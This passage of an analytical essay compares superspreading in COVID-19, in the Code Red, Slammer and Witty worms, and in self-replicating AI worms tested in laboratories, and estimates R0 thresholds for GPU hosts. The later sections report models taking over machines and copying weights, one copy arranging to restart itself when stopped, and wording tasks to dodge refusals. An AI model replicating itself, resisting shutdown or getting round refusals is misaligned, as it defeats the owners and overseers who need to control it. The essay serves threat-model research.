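Other evidence suggests that biology plays a larger role. *Heterogeneity in transmissibility and shedding SARS-CoV-2 via droplets and aerosols* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared COVID-19, SARS and the 2009 pandemic influenza. Wider variation in viral load was associated with a smaller k. The correlation was −0.73 in the studies least prone to bias, but only −0.26 in all studies. Three viruses are a small basis for a general relationship. Quilty and colleagues also point out that most of the underlying studies measured each patient's viral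 load only once, so a patient tested on a day when their load was high would look like someone who is always highly infectious.

Superspreaders are a group only if they share a lasting, recognizable trait, and neither explanation by itself implies that they do. The two people with the most recorded infections in the McKee review were a lecturer in Tonghua, China, who infected 81 of 104 contacts, and a fitness instructor in Hong Kong, who infected 101 of 300. Their jobs are visible and don't change from week to week. But someone who infects a hundred people at a Christmas party may have few contacts for the rest of the year.

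Among cases with more than 100 contacts, 28% infected more than five others, compared with 2% of those with ten contacts or fewer. Superspreaders, which the review defines as people who infect more than five others, were also more likely to be adults and to have symptoms. Neither sex nor the test values that indicate viral load made a significant difference. Studies reported the number of contacts for only 6% of cases, so it may be a less reliable guide to who will be a superspreader than these percentages suggest. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, since nobody with five contacts can infect six people. Investigators may also list more contacts once they know that an outbreak was large.

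Taube and colleagues looked for a different sign of a lasting pattern by testing whether superspreaders tend to infect future superspreaders. In 12 of 18 outbreaks this happened more often than they expected by chance, which they call preliminary support for the idea. But their benchmark is too low, because it treats everyone who infected at least one person as an equally likely source of the next superspreader, even though superspreaders infect far more people than other transmitters do. If a tenth of transmitters cause half of all infections, chance alone will make them the source of about half of the later superspreaders, while the benchmark predicts about a tenth. We would therefore expect the same result even if people infected by superspreaders were no more likely than others to become superspreaders.

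### How small is k?

For COVID-19, McKee and colleagues fitted the negative binomial distribution to 9,591 cases from 259 studies, mostly from before new variants spread and vaccination became widespread. Two thirds of the cases infected nobody. The average was 0.88 infections per case and k was 0.27, which implies that 17% of cases caused 80% of infections. Luck explains only part of this concentration. If everyone had been equally infectious, 41% of cases would have infected nobody, and the 41% who infected the most people would have caused 80% of infections.

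Several other reviews and models give estimates for COVID-19 and related diseases. *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* (Wegehaupt, Endo and Vassall, 2023) combines results from 28 studies. *A Bayesian modelling framework with model comparison for epidemics with super-spreading* (2025) estimates k for two outbreaks in New Zealand from new case counts over time, without records of who infected whom. *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19* (2021) covers three coronavirus diseases. For comparison, *Dynamics of trachoma infection in West Africa* (2026) gives an example of fairly even transmission.

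| Infection | Source | k |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | McKee and colleagues | 0.27 |
| COVID-19 | Wegehaupt and colleagues | Median 0.31, pooled 0.41 |
| COVID-19, New Zealand | *A Bayesian modelling framework with model comparison for epidemics with super-spreading* | 0.32 and 0.41 |
| COVID-19, SARS and MERS | Taube and colleagues | Medians 0.14, 0.06 and 0.24 |
| SARS | *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19* | 0.12 to 0.20 |
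| MERS | *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19* | 0.06 to 2.94 |
| Trachoma, two villages | *Dynamics of trachoma infection in West Africa* | 1.6 and 1.8 |

Nearly all estimates of k for COVID-19 are below 1, but individual studies range from 0.04 to 2.97. The highest value is suspect. Wegehaupt and colleagues list it for a study of viral genomes in Israel, alongside that study's finding that 5 to 10% of cases caused 80% of infections. With a k near 3 and an R above 1, at least 38% of cases would have been needed to cause 80% of infections. This outlier probably accounts for much of the gap between Wegehaupt and colleagues' pooled estimate and their median.

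*Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* (2023) applies one method to 16 data sets on seven infections, and its estimates of k still range from 0.03 for an outbreak of MERS to 0.85 for one of COVID-19. Three of the infections have more than one data set, and the estimates are reasonably consistent only for SARS, so ranking diseases by k would mean little.

Some of this variation is real, since k depends on where people meet. In Hunan, China, it was 0.72 for transmission within households, 0.19 for social contacts and 0.14 for contacts in the wider community. In the McKee review, households had among the highest infection rates of any setting, at 29% of those exposed, but household size limits how many people one case can infect there.

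Much of the rest comes from how researchers treat cases with no recorded infections. Often nobody traced these cases' contacts, and counting them as zeros makes transmission look more concentrated than it was. In the Indian state of Karnataka, k was 0.04 when researchers included all 6,824 cases but 0.12 when they included only the 956 whose contacts had definitely been traced.

Taube and colleagues tested how much this matters by recalculating k without the cases who had not been recorded as infecting anyone. The estimates rose about tenfold, to 0.87 for SARS, and Ebola and MERS no longer looked overdispersed. This overcorrects, because they removed all the zeros from the data but still fitted a distribution that includes zeros. Zhao and colleagues (2021), whose study is in the Wegehaupt review, also left out the zeros but adjusted the distribution to match. Their k for Hong Kong was 0.32,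 compared with 0.43 in an earlier analysis that kept the zeros, and for Tianjin it was 0.18 instead of 0.25.

The data are also biased before anyone fits a distribution. Investigators are more likely to notice a cluster than a single case, and journals are more likely to publish it, so introductions that died out immediately are missing. If it is unclear who infected a patient, investigators may blame a known superspreader, which lowers the estimate of k. McKee and colleagues' confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.28 is narrow because there were many cases, and it doesn't account for these biases.

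Finally, k changes when people's behavior does. In the British simulation it fell from 0.48 before the pandemic to 0.25 in the first lockdown and 0.12 to 0.17 during the rest of 2020, as many people cut their contacts to almost none while others kept going to work. R fell too, to 0.37 in the first lockdown, so the smaller k did not mean greater danger. Frequent rapid testing also lowered k in some scenarios. It reduced the proportion of simulated cases that infected more than ten others, but increased the proportion that infected nobody by even more.

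## Unequal hosts in computer worms

Epidemiologists can seldom observe how infectious a person is, so they infer it from who falls ill. Computer worms leave better records because they infect machines by sending network messages, called probes, that researchers can count. Three worms that spread between 2001 and 2004, Code Red, Slammer and Witty, provide enough data to examine whether core groups and superspreading also exist in software.

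All three worms chose their targets at random from the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* describes the network such worms spread over as almost completely connected. Since almost any machine can send a message to any other, a machine's infectiousness depends mainly on how many probes it sends per second.

### Fast and slow copies

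The Slammer worm appeared on January 25, 2003, and infected at least 75,000 machines. It reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that the whole worm fit into a single small message that needed no reply, so each copy sent probes as fast as its machine's connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (Weaver, Staniford and colleagues) gives the rate as 280 probes per second on a 1-megabit connection and 28,000 on a 100-megabit one. The highest rate Moore and colleagues observed directly was 26,000 probes per second, and the average per copy during early growth was about 4,000. After three minutes, all the copies together were sending more than 55 million probes per second.

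Each copy of Code Red, by contrast, ran 100 searches at once, and each search had to wait for an address to answer, or give up on it, before trying another. The program spent most of its time waiting, so a faster connection helped little. CAIDA observed about 11 probes per second per machine, while Weaver and colleagues put the rate at about 6. CAIDA also noted wide variation in workload and connection speed, but the waiting limited how much faster one machine could probe than another. Code Red infected about 359,000 machines in 14 hours, nearly five times as many as Slammer. At 11 probes per second each, they would have sent about 4 million probes per second in total, less than a tenth of Slammer's peak.

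A simplified example shows how unequal Slammer's hosts could have been. Suppose every machine had either a 1-megabit or a 100-megabit connection. For the average to be 4,000 probes per second, 13% of machines would need the faster connection. Those machines would send 94% of all probes and cause about 94% of infections.

An infected machine could also become less infectious when its neighbors were infected, which doesn't normally happen with people who have a contagious disease. Infected machines at the same site often shared one internet connection, so each new infection there could slow the others down. With 75,000 machines infected, 55 million probes per second is about 730 per machine, less than a fifth of the early average.

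### Witty's sending rates

The Witty worm spread in March 2004 among machines running certain security products. It infected about 12,000 machines and peaked after roughly 45 minutes. Like Slammer, it sent probes as fast as it could. Researchers recorded some of these probes with network telescopes, which are large blocks of unused addresses where almost any incoming traffic is abnormal. A telescope that covers 1/256 of all addresses should receive about one in 256 random probes.

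*Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) used this small sample to work out how fast each infected machine had been sending probes. Witty chose its targets with a simple random-number generator, which calculated each number from the one before. Every probe revealed parts of four consecutive numbers. The missing half of the first number had 65,536 possible values, and only one of them fitted the rest of the probe.

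Once they knew the generator's position at two probes from the same machine, they could count the steps between them. Each probe took four steps. For example, if two probes arrived a second apart and were separated by 4,672 steps, the machine had sent 1,168 probes in that second. At an average of 1,070 bytes per probe, that is about 10 megabits per second.

About 25% of the infected machines sent at 10 megabits per second and about 50% at 100, the common speeds of network equipment at the time. Estimates from a second telescope agreed closely for all but about 1% of machines.

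Many of these probes never arrived. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimated rates from the probes that reached CAIDA's telescope. By this measure, 61% of machines sent only 11 to 60 probes per second, and the average was 357. If both studies' percentages apply to the same machines, at least a third of machines lost about 95% of their probes. Shared connections explain part of the loss. Kumar and colleagues found that only 20% of the machines with heavy losses were the sole infected machine in their block of 65,536 addresses, compared with 50% of those with lighter losses.

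Only probes that arrive can infect anything, so the delivered rates are the better measure of infectiousness, and they are also more unequal. The slow 61% delivered at most about 10% of all probes. Another 38 machines, 0.3% of those infected, sent more than 80 megabits per second for over an hour. They produced roughly 3 to 8% of the traffic, depending on whether one compares them with the average at the peak or over the whole outbreak. Shannon and Moore caution that some of the fastest addresses may each have belonged to several machines.

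Even the delivered rate depended on the destination as well as the sender. Kumar and colleagues compared the two telescopes' estimates for fast machines in 900 internet domains. After they corrected for losses at the telescopes themselves, the estimates agreed to within 5% for only 29 domains. Probes from universities were more likely to reach CAIDA's telescope, while those from commercial networks were more likely to reach the one in Wisconsin.

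### Speed and susceptibility

Slammer's random probes were just as likely to hit a machine with a slow connection as one with a fast connection. The fast machines therefore spread the worm more without catching it more often, which made them superspreaders, much like the men with symptomless gonorrhea. R0 was the same as if every machine had sent probes at the average rate. The 1 + CV² formula doesn't apply here because it requires the fast machines to catch the worm more often too. In the simplified example with two connection speeds, where the CV² of sending rates is 5.6, the formula would wrongly multiply R0 by 6.6.

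The two traits overlapped slightly in Code Red II, an unrelated worm that appeared in August 2001 and attacked the same machines as Code Red. According to CAIDA, it ran 600 searches at once on machines whose system language was Chinese and 300 on all others. Machines in China and Taiwan were also more likely to be vulnerable. By August 14, owners there had patched only 13 to 15% of the machines in CAIDA's survey, compared with 60% in the United States. But China and Taiwan accounted for 9% of the machines that Code Red had infected in July. Even if twice as many searches meant twice as many probes, the overlap would probably have raised R0 by less than a tenth.

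Witty's hosts differed in susceptibility because of a programming error. The worm never probed about 10% of addresses and probed another 10% twice as often as the rest. Of the machines it would infect in its first 75 minutes, it had reached half of the double-probed ones after 1,000 seconds, but only a third of the normally probed ones. There is no reason to think that the double-probed machines had faster connections, so this difference in susceptibility shouldn't have raised R0 either.

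Hosts also differed, by much more, in how many addresses they monitored. Some of the vulnerable products monitored all traffic on a network link, and a probe to any address on that link could infect them. A machine that monitored 65,536 addresses was therefore about 65,536 times as easy to infect as an ordinary one. Errata Security (2014), a computer-security blog, calculated that Witty would have infected 90% of such machines within 1.2 seconds, but would have taken 370 seconds to infect 90% of machines monitoring only 32 addresses.

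These monitors may explain Witty's unusually fast start. CAIDA's network telescope recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, which Shannon and Moore considered practically impossible with random probing. They concluded that the attacker had used a list of targets or had already taken over some machines. Kumar and colleagues traced most of the early infections to a US military installation and also thought a list was more likely.

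Errata Security disagreed, based on an analysis similar to genetic sequencing. Witty padded its probes to random lengths with leftover data from the sending machine's memory, and later copies inherited some of this padding. If the attacker had started with a hundred targets, there should have been about a hundred original versions of the padding, but there were only two. Errata Security argued that the army's monitors, which were on fast links and watched large parts of the internet's address space, infected one another within a fraction of a second.

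Kumar and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation because they found that many of the early machines began to send before any probe had reached their own block of 65,536 addresses. But according to Errata Security, the army's monitors had addresses assigned to one base while they watched traffic at others. In that case, a search of their own block would have missed the probes that infected them. The padding makes the blog's account more convincing, although its author didn't know how many monitors the army had or how many addresses each one watched.

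Errata Security also found that 80% of infected machines descended from a single third-generation machine. That machine may have infected only a few of them directly, because a machine infected in the first third of a second has many generations in which to accumulate descendants.

If the monitors do explain the early infections, Witty had a small class of hosts that were both very easy to infect and very infectious. If 110 monitors had each watched a different block of 65,536 addresses, together they would have covered 7.2 million addresses, 600 times as many as the 12,000 vulnerable machines had. Almost every early victim would have been a monitor, and R0 would have been very high. Within seconds, though, the worm would have infected all the monitors, and its growth would have slowed to an ordinary pace.

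### Clusters of victims

Vulnerable machines are unevenly spread over the internet's addresses. Chen and Ji (2008), in *An Information-Theoretical View of Network-Aware Malware Attacks*, measure this unevenness with what they call the non-uniformity factor. They divide all addresses into n equal blocks, or subnets, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be each subnet's share of the vulnerable machines. The factor is

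n × (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The number of subnets, n, times the sum of their squared shares of vulnerable machines equals 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation of the number of vulnerable machines per subnet. Suppose four subnets contain 70, 10, 10 and 10 vulnerable machines. The shares give 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08. 1 + CV² is the mean of the squared counts divided by the square of the mean count, or 1,300/25² = 2.08. The two results match for any counts because each share is a count divided by the total, and the total is n times the mean.

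Chen and Ji calculated the factor for five sets of addresses, using both 256 large subnets and 65,536 small ones.

| Data set | Addresses | Factor, 256 subnets | Factor, 65,536 subnets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion reports from over 1,600 detection systems | 7,694,291 | 7.9 | 31.2 |
| Senders of unwanted traffic to a large network | 2,355,150 | 8.4 | 43.2 |
| Senders of unwanted traffic to a university | 448,894 | 9.0 | 52.2 |
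| Witty victims | 55,909 | 12.0 | 126.7 |
| Web servers | 13,866 | 7.8 | 50.2 |

Chance accounts for little of this. If the 13,866 web servers were scattered at random over the small subnets, the factor would be about 5.7, and for the larger data sets it would be closer to 1. Reserved and unused subnets explain more, since spreading addresses evenly over a quarter of all subnets would give a factor of 4. The Witty value may be too high because the data set has several times as many addresses as there were infected machines. Many machines changed address during the outbreak, and a network that often reassigns addresses would look more crowded than it was.

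A worm that probes nearby addresses more often can exploit this clustering. In the example with four subnets, suppose every probe goes to an address in the sender's own subnet. Early on, 70% of infected machines are in the crowded subnet, where vulnerable machines are 2.8 times as common as average. The other 30% are in subnets where they are 0.4 times as common. On average, a probe is 0.7 × 2.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.08 times as likely to find a victim as one sent to a random address. A subnet's share of the vulnerable machines affects both the chance that the sender is there and the number of victims around it.

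A worm that sent all its probes locally would never leave its first subnet. Code Red II sent half of its probes to addresses in the same large subnet, three eighths to the same small subnet and one eighth anywhere. With Chen and Ji's values for web servers, its probes would have found victims about 1/8 + 1/2 × 7.8 + 3/8 × 50.2 = 23 times as often as random probes. With the values from the intrusion reports, the figure would be about 16 times.

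A worm gains most from probing nearby addresses at the start, because it soon runs out of local victims. Chen and Ji simulated worms with Code Red's sending rate and 360,000 vulnerable machines. A worm that probed at random took 10 hours to infect 99% of the machines. One that sent three quarters of its probes to the infected machine's own large subnet took about 3.5 hours, and one that favored the machine's own small subnet took about an hour. All the simulated worms started in the subnet with the most vulnerable machines, which is the best place for a worm that prefers nearby addresses.

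The non-uniformity factor measures how clustered the victims are, not how much they differ in infectiousness. It could be 50 even if every machine sent 10 probes per second. Clustering affects only worms that prefer nearby addresses. Witty's victims were the most clustered in the table, but Witty probed at random, so their clustering did not speed it up. With a worm like Code Red II, machines in crowded subnets catch and transmit the infection more often, but the same machines would lose that advantage in a sparse subnet.

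### Did any worm have a core group?

Ordinary copies of Code Red, Slammer and Witty found new victims so quickly that these worms did not depend on a small group of machines the way gonorrhea depends on its core group. The table shows how long an average copy would take to hit a vulnerable machine when nearly all vulnerable machines are still uninfected.

| Worm | Vulnerable machines | Probes per second, average copy | Time to hit one |
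|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 359,000 | 11 | 18 minutes |
| Slammer | 75,000 | 4,000 | 14 seconds |
| Witty | 12,000 | 357 | 17 minutes |

Many of Code Red's hosts seem to have been office computers that people switched off in the evening. If an infection lasted an eight-hour working day, R0 would be about 26, and stopping the worm would have required protecting 96% of the vulnerable machines. Code Red's hosts had similar sending rates, so protecting a small group of them could not have made that much difference.

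Slammer's fast machines caused a large share of infections, but the worm could have kept spreading without them. Suppose half of the vulnerable machines had been protected, including all the fast ones, and the other half had 1-megabit connections. Each copy would still have infected about nine machines in its first hour.

Witty's monitors come closest to a core group, since they were few, extremely easy to infect and on fast links. But half of the infected machines were still active after 12 hours, long enough for an average copy to infect about 40 others, so the worm could have persisted without the monitors. They mainly made it spread sooner. Growing from one infected machine to 110 takes about as many doublings as growing from 110 to 12,000, so without them Witty would have taken roughly twice as long to reach its peak.

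Worms that spread by e-mail are more likely to have a core group. They send themselves to addresses in the victim's address book or stored messages, and so follow existing links between people. *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* treats these links as two-way, so a well-connected user is more likely both to receive the worm and to pass it on. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* reports a calculation, based on address books at a large university, that protecting roughly the best-connected 10% of the network would prevent an epidemic. In theory, that 10% would be a core group in the strict sense. But in a network that linked people who had recently exchanged e-mail, about 87% would have needed protection, so whether a small core exists depends on which links the worm uses.

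## AI replicators: how much more a machine with a GPU contributes

Any machine infected with Slammer could spread it unaided, and a fast connection only sped this up. An AI replicator needs more from its host, because a language model has to plan each step of an attack, and the models that have spread in laboratory tests mostly need a large GPU. An office printer can't run such a model, so a copy there can't infect other machines on its own. That would make hosts extremely unequal, because a few GPU hosts would supply the reasoning behind every infection.

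Two experiments from the first half of 2026 provide most of the evidence. One included machines with and without GPUs but gave every copy access to the same computing power. In the other, every target had a GPU.

### A worm among 33 machines

Guan and colleagues built an isolated network resembling a company's, with 33 virtual machines that included servers, workstations and small devices such as a printer and a camera. They designated five of the machines as GPU hosts. In each of 15 runs, they released one copy of their worm from an extra machine and let it run for seven days without human involvement. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

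On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations. The worm took about five days to reach half of the network, whereas Slammer infected most of its victims within minutes. The worm was slower mostly because it needed hundreds of calls to the language model for each target.

Summed across the 33 machines, 337 of 996 takeover attempts succeeded, about one in three. The worm took over one machine on the first attempt in all 15 runs, but another only once in 54 attempts. It spread as far as it did because its copies kept trying machines that earlier attempts had failed to take over.

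In the worm's design, each infected GPU host runs its own language model and so adds reasoning capacity, while copies on other machines only use it. But the 15 runs didn't test this part of the design. Guan and colleagues had 30 GPUs and wanted to run all the experiments at once, so every copy drew on one shared pool, which didn't grow when the worm took over a GPU host. Each copy's requests passed back through its ancestors to the first machine, and from there to the pool.

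As a result, the runs can't show how much more infectious a GPU makes a machine. Guan and colleagues drew a family tree for each run but didn't list how many copies each machine produced. Even a full count would show little about GPUs, because the copies on GPU hosts had no more computing power than the others.

The shared pool may also have affected how the epidemic grew. The number of copies increased linearly at first, rather than exponentially, and then more slowly. We would expect linear growth if computing power was the bottleneck, because new copies would have to share a fixed amount of it. The small size of the network could also explain the linear growth.

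Guan and colleagues tested GPU hosts separately, with real GPUs attached. They gave the worm administrator access to each machine so that they were testing only its ability to copy itself. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), the worm started both a new copy and a working language model. It started an ordinary copy, without a model of its own, in 30 of 32. Most of the difference arose because the model software was hard to install and run. Where that failed, the worm could still start a copy that relied on GPUs elsewhere, so some machines with a suitable GPU would contribute no more than a machine without one.

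The network was also unusually easy to infect. Every machine was meant to have at least one exploitable weakness, none had antivirus software or other active defenses, and each could reach all the others. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the experiment is stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt to different machines than that it can spread unnoticed.

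### When every target has a GPU

Air and colleagues gave each model the address of a single vulnerable machine with suitable GPUs. An attempt succeeded if the model took over the machine and left a working language model there. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The commercial Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied the largest Qwen model.

| Model | Model it copied | Successes | Rate |
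|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
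| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% |

The newest commercial model in the table came out in March 2026, so current models would probably do better. Opus's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. But the 81% applies to only one generation, because Opus 4.6 leaves behind a Qwen model, and the next attempt would succeed at Qwen's rate.

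The rates leave out attempts in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 times, and counting those attempts lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. Estimates of R0 should include refusals, because a copy that refuses to attack infects no other machines. But refusals depended on how the researchers worded the task, and someone deliberately releasing a replicator could choose wording that the model seldom refuses.

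Air and colleagues also tested whether copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B could make further copies. The success rate was 19% for the first machine in the chain, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The later copies were better at breaking in, gaining full control of the target in 94% and 96% of attempts, compared with 64% for the original. But they failed more often at transferring the weights and starting the model. Each machine in the chain had a different weakness, and there were only 25 successes, so the decline may have little to do with the number of generations.

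In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and didn't intervene again until they ended the experiment after the third step. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, which shows how quickly the model can spread from one machine to the next when the next GPU host is already known. Each copy had only one prepared target and could produce at most one successor, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of copies would grow.

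### Why success per attempt is not R0

R0 is the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts a copy makes during its lifetime. A replicator that succeeds 6% of the time needs about 17 attempts per copy to exceed an R0 of 1, and one that succeeds 33% of the time needs just over three. Neither experiment measured how many attempts a copy would make on the open internet.

That number depends on how long a copy takes to find a suitable target and how long it survives. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organizations to detect an intrusion. If a copy survives that long and takes a day to find and attack each GPU host, it makes 10 attempts, and a 19% success rate gives an R0 of 1.9. If finding and attacking each host takes a week, the copy makes 1.4 attempts on average and R0 is 0.27, or about 1.2 with an 81% success rate. Air and colleagues expect the search to be the main obstacle,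 because few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs and fewer still are both reachable and vulnerable.

The survival time is just as uncertain. Owners may notice a fully occupied GPU sooner than other intrusions. But in two of the runs by Guan and colleagues, a copy set up the machine to restart it if anyone stopped it, without being told to, which would lengthen the infection.

We can't estimate R0 from the number of infected machines either. In the 33-machine network, an average run ended with 20.4 copies plus the original, so each had produced 20.4/21.4 = 0.95 new copies on average. Any family tree that starts with one copy and stops growing has an average just below 1, because every copy except the first has exactly one parent, so the 0.95 doesn't show that R0 was just below the threshold.

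### A threshold of 6.6

A simple model shows how the need for GPUs affects R0. Suppose 5 of every 33 vulnerable machines in a large network are GPU hosts, the same proportion as in the experimental network, and all the machines are equally easy to infect. Only GPU hosts add reasoning capacity. We credit each infection to the GPU host that supplied the reasoning for it, even if another machine launched the attack.

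Let m be the number of infections that one GPU host causes in this sense before its owner removes the replicator. On average, 5/33 of the newly infected machines are GPU hosts, and only these can supply the reasoning for further infections. Therefore

R0 = m × 5/33

For R0 to exceed 1, each GPU host must cause more than 33/5 = 6.6 infections (m > 6.6). If each causes 10, about 1.5 of them are in other GPU hosts and the replicator spreads. If each causes 5, only 0.76 are, and it dies out.

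A replicator below the threshold can still infect many machines. With an m of 5, one infected GPU host leads to an average of 5/(1 − 25/33), or about 21, further infections before the chain ends. That is close to the 20.4 copies in the experiment, so reaching 20 machines doesn't by itself show that a replicator could sustain itself in a larger network.

In this model the GPU hosts are superspreaders, like Slammer's fast machines, so the differences in infectiousness between hosts don't raise R0. When 5 of 33 hosts do all the transmitting, 1 + CV² is also 6.6, but this would multiply R0 only if the GPU hosts were the only machines that caught the infection. R0 would then equal m, and the outbreak would grow if each GPU host caused just over one infection. Air and colleagues' experiment resembles this case because all of its targets were GPU hosts.

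More generally, the threshold is 1 divided by the share of new infections that fall on GPU hosts. In the runs by Guan and colleagues, GPU hosts accounted for 56 of the 337 takeovers, which gives a threshold of 6.0. That is close to the value for equal susceptibility, but the researchers had chosen every machine's weaknesses.

Failed installations raise the threshold. In the separate test with real GPUs, 30 attempts produced a copy, but only 22 of those copies had their own language model. If the same fraction held throughout the network, each working GPU host would have to cause 9 infections (6.6 × 30/22) instead of 6.6.

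The shared pool allows a rough estimate of whether a GPU host could cause that many infections. It had 30 GPUs for 15 runs, or two per run, and an average run produced 20.4 copies in a week, so each GPU produced about 10 copies per week. At this rate, a GPU host would cause 6.6 infections in four and a half days and 9 in a little over six. If its owner took the median 10 days to detect the infection, R0 would be well above 1.

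The estimate could be too low or too high. If the GPUs were idle part of the time, or if the worm slowed because it was running out of uninfected machines, one GPU could cause more than 10 infections a week. But on a real network the worm would also spend time on machines it couldn't infect. If that took up half its effort, a GPU host would need nine days to cause 6.6 infections.

The assumed share of GPU hosts matters even more. If they made up 1 in 100 vulnerable machines instead of 5 in 33, the threshold would be 100 infections, which would take one GPU almost ten weeks at the same rate. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs over four years, most of them with enough memory for the worm's model. We can't infer the share of vulnerable machines with GPUs from this estimate, because one server can contain several GPUs and many aren't reachable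 from the internet.

Even above the threshold, a replicator that starts from one machine may die out early by chance.

### What the other machines add

The two-class model probably underestimates how much machines without a GPU contribute to the spread. Some GPU hosts accept connections only from inside their own network. An infected printer on such a network can't run the language model, but it can relay attacks planned on a GPU host elsewhere. It may also hold information that leads to a GPU host, such as an address or a password.

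In the 33-machine network, for example, Guan and colleagues list one of the five GPU hosts as a machine the worm could enter by reusing login details, which it typically had to find on other machines. The worm took over that host in all 15 runs. The network probably understates the value of reach, though, because every machine in it could already connect to every other.

The model can include this by assuming that some infected machines without a GPU each lead the replicator to one GPU host it would otherwise have missed.

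| Machines without a GPU that lead to an extra GPU host | Infections each GPU host must cause |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6 |
| 1 in 20 | 5.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.2 |
| 1 in 5 | 3.1 |

The threshold falls by more than a third if just one in ten such machines gives access to a GPU host. Nobody has measured the real fraction, which would depend on how an organization divides its network and where it stores its passwords.

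An accident during the experiments suggests that a machine holding the passwords to many others could contribute more to the spread than a machine with a GPU. In one run, which they excluded from their results, Guan and colleagues mistakenly packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm. It found them and spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which started a second wave.

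Machines without a GPU also add to the load on the replicator's GPU hosts, because they need reasoning but can't provide it. If many copies share one GPU host, each waits longer for its next instruction. The experiment didn't show what happens when dozens of copies depend on a single GPU, because its shared pool could handle about ten requests at a time per run, roughly what a worm with a few GPU hosts would have.

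### Replicators that run without a GPU host

The model also makes a more basic assumption, that a replicator needs a GPU host. Zhou and Freeman, who work at the AI company Anthropic, dispute this. In their tests, AI models with up to 30 billion parameters could perform many of the steps of replication on cheap devices, but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 completed the whole process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

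In simplified tests, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). The devices were set up to accept connections without authentication, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Reuters, 2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

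Cheap devices are also slow. The Anthropic team bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across all of them. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of one. If attacking one target takes 300 calls to the model and each call produces 500 tokens, the 15 boxes would need about four and a half days per target, even if processing the prompts took no time. Running a second model of that size would require taking over 15 more boxes.

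Smaller models are faster and fit on a single device, but they are less reliable. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls the lights in his house and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to use. The model tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was an informal test of one model, but a replicator has to complete many more steps without a serious mistake.

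If replicators of this kind become reliable, even devices without a GPU will begin to contribute a little to the spread, though GPU hosts will still contribute much more because they run better models much faster. A replicator could then persist without GPU hosts, so protecting them would slow it down but might not stop it.

A replicator doesn't have to carry a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and use a language model that somebody else hosts. Such an agent only has to copy its text files, which is far easier than copying a model's weights, but it depends more on outside resources. Machines with paid access to a hosted model would matter most for its spread, whether or not they have a GPU. Guan and colleagues deliberately kept their worm from using any such access it found. They note that a future worm might use it, although the companies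 that host the models could cut off that access.

### Outside the laboratory

AI agents have already broken into computer systems, but there is no confirmed case of an AI replicator spreading outside a laboratory. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes incidents in which agents have broken out of their containment or into other systems from full escape, which he considered still hypothetical in October 2026. His main example is an attack in the spring and summer of 2026 that involved a swarm of AI agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

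In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents left their restricted environments and took unauthorized actions elsewhere. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks together. In another, agents in a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute invented human identities to deceive people.

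These incidents show that agents can get into systems they aren't supposed to enter, which is one part of replication. But an agent that edits a wiki while its model runs on its developer's computers has not copied itself, and the developer can still switch it off. The Anthropic researchers wrote of their own work in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". So there are no field data on how long a copy would survive or how often it would find a GPU host, and R0 depends on both.

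## AI replicators: are the powerful machines also the poorly secured ones?

The threshold of 6.6 infections per GPU host is based on the assumption that GPU hosts are as easy to infect as other machines, which may not be true. A large GPU is expensive, so its owner might guard it better than an office printer. But many people set up AI software in a hurry, and some leave it open to anyone on the internet.

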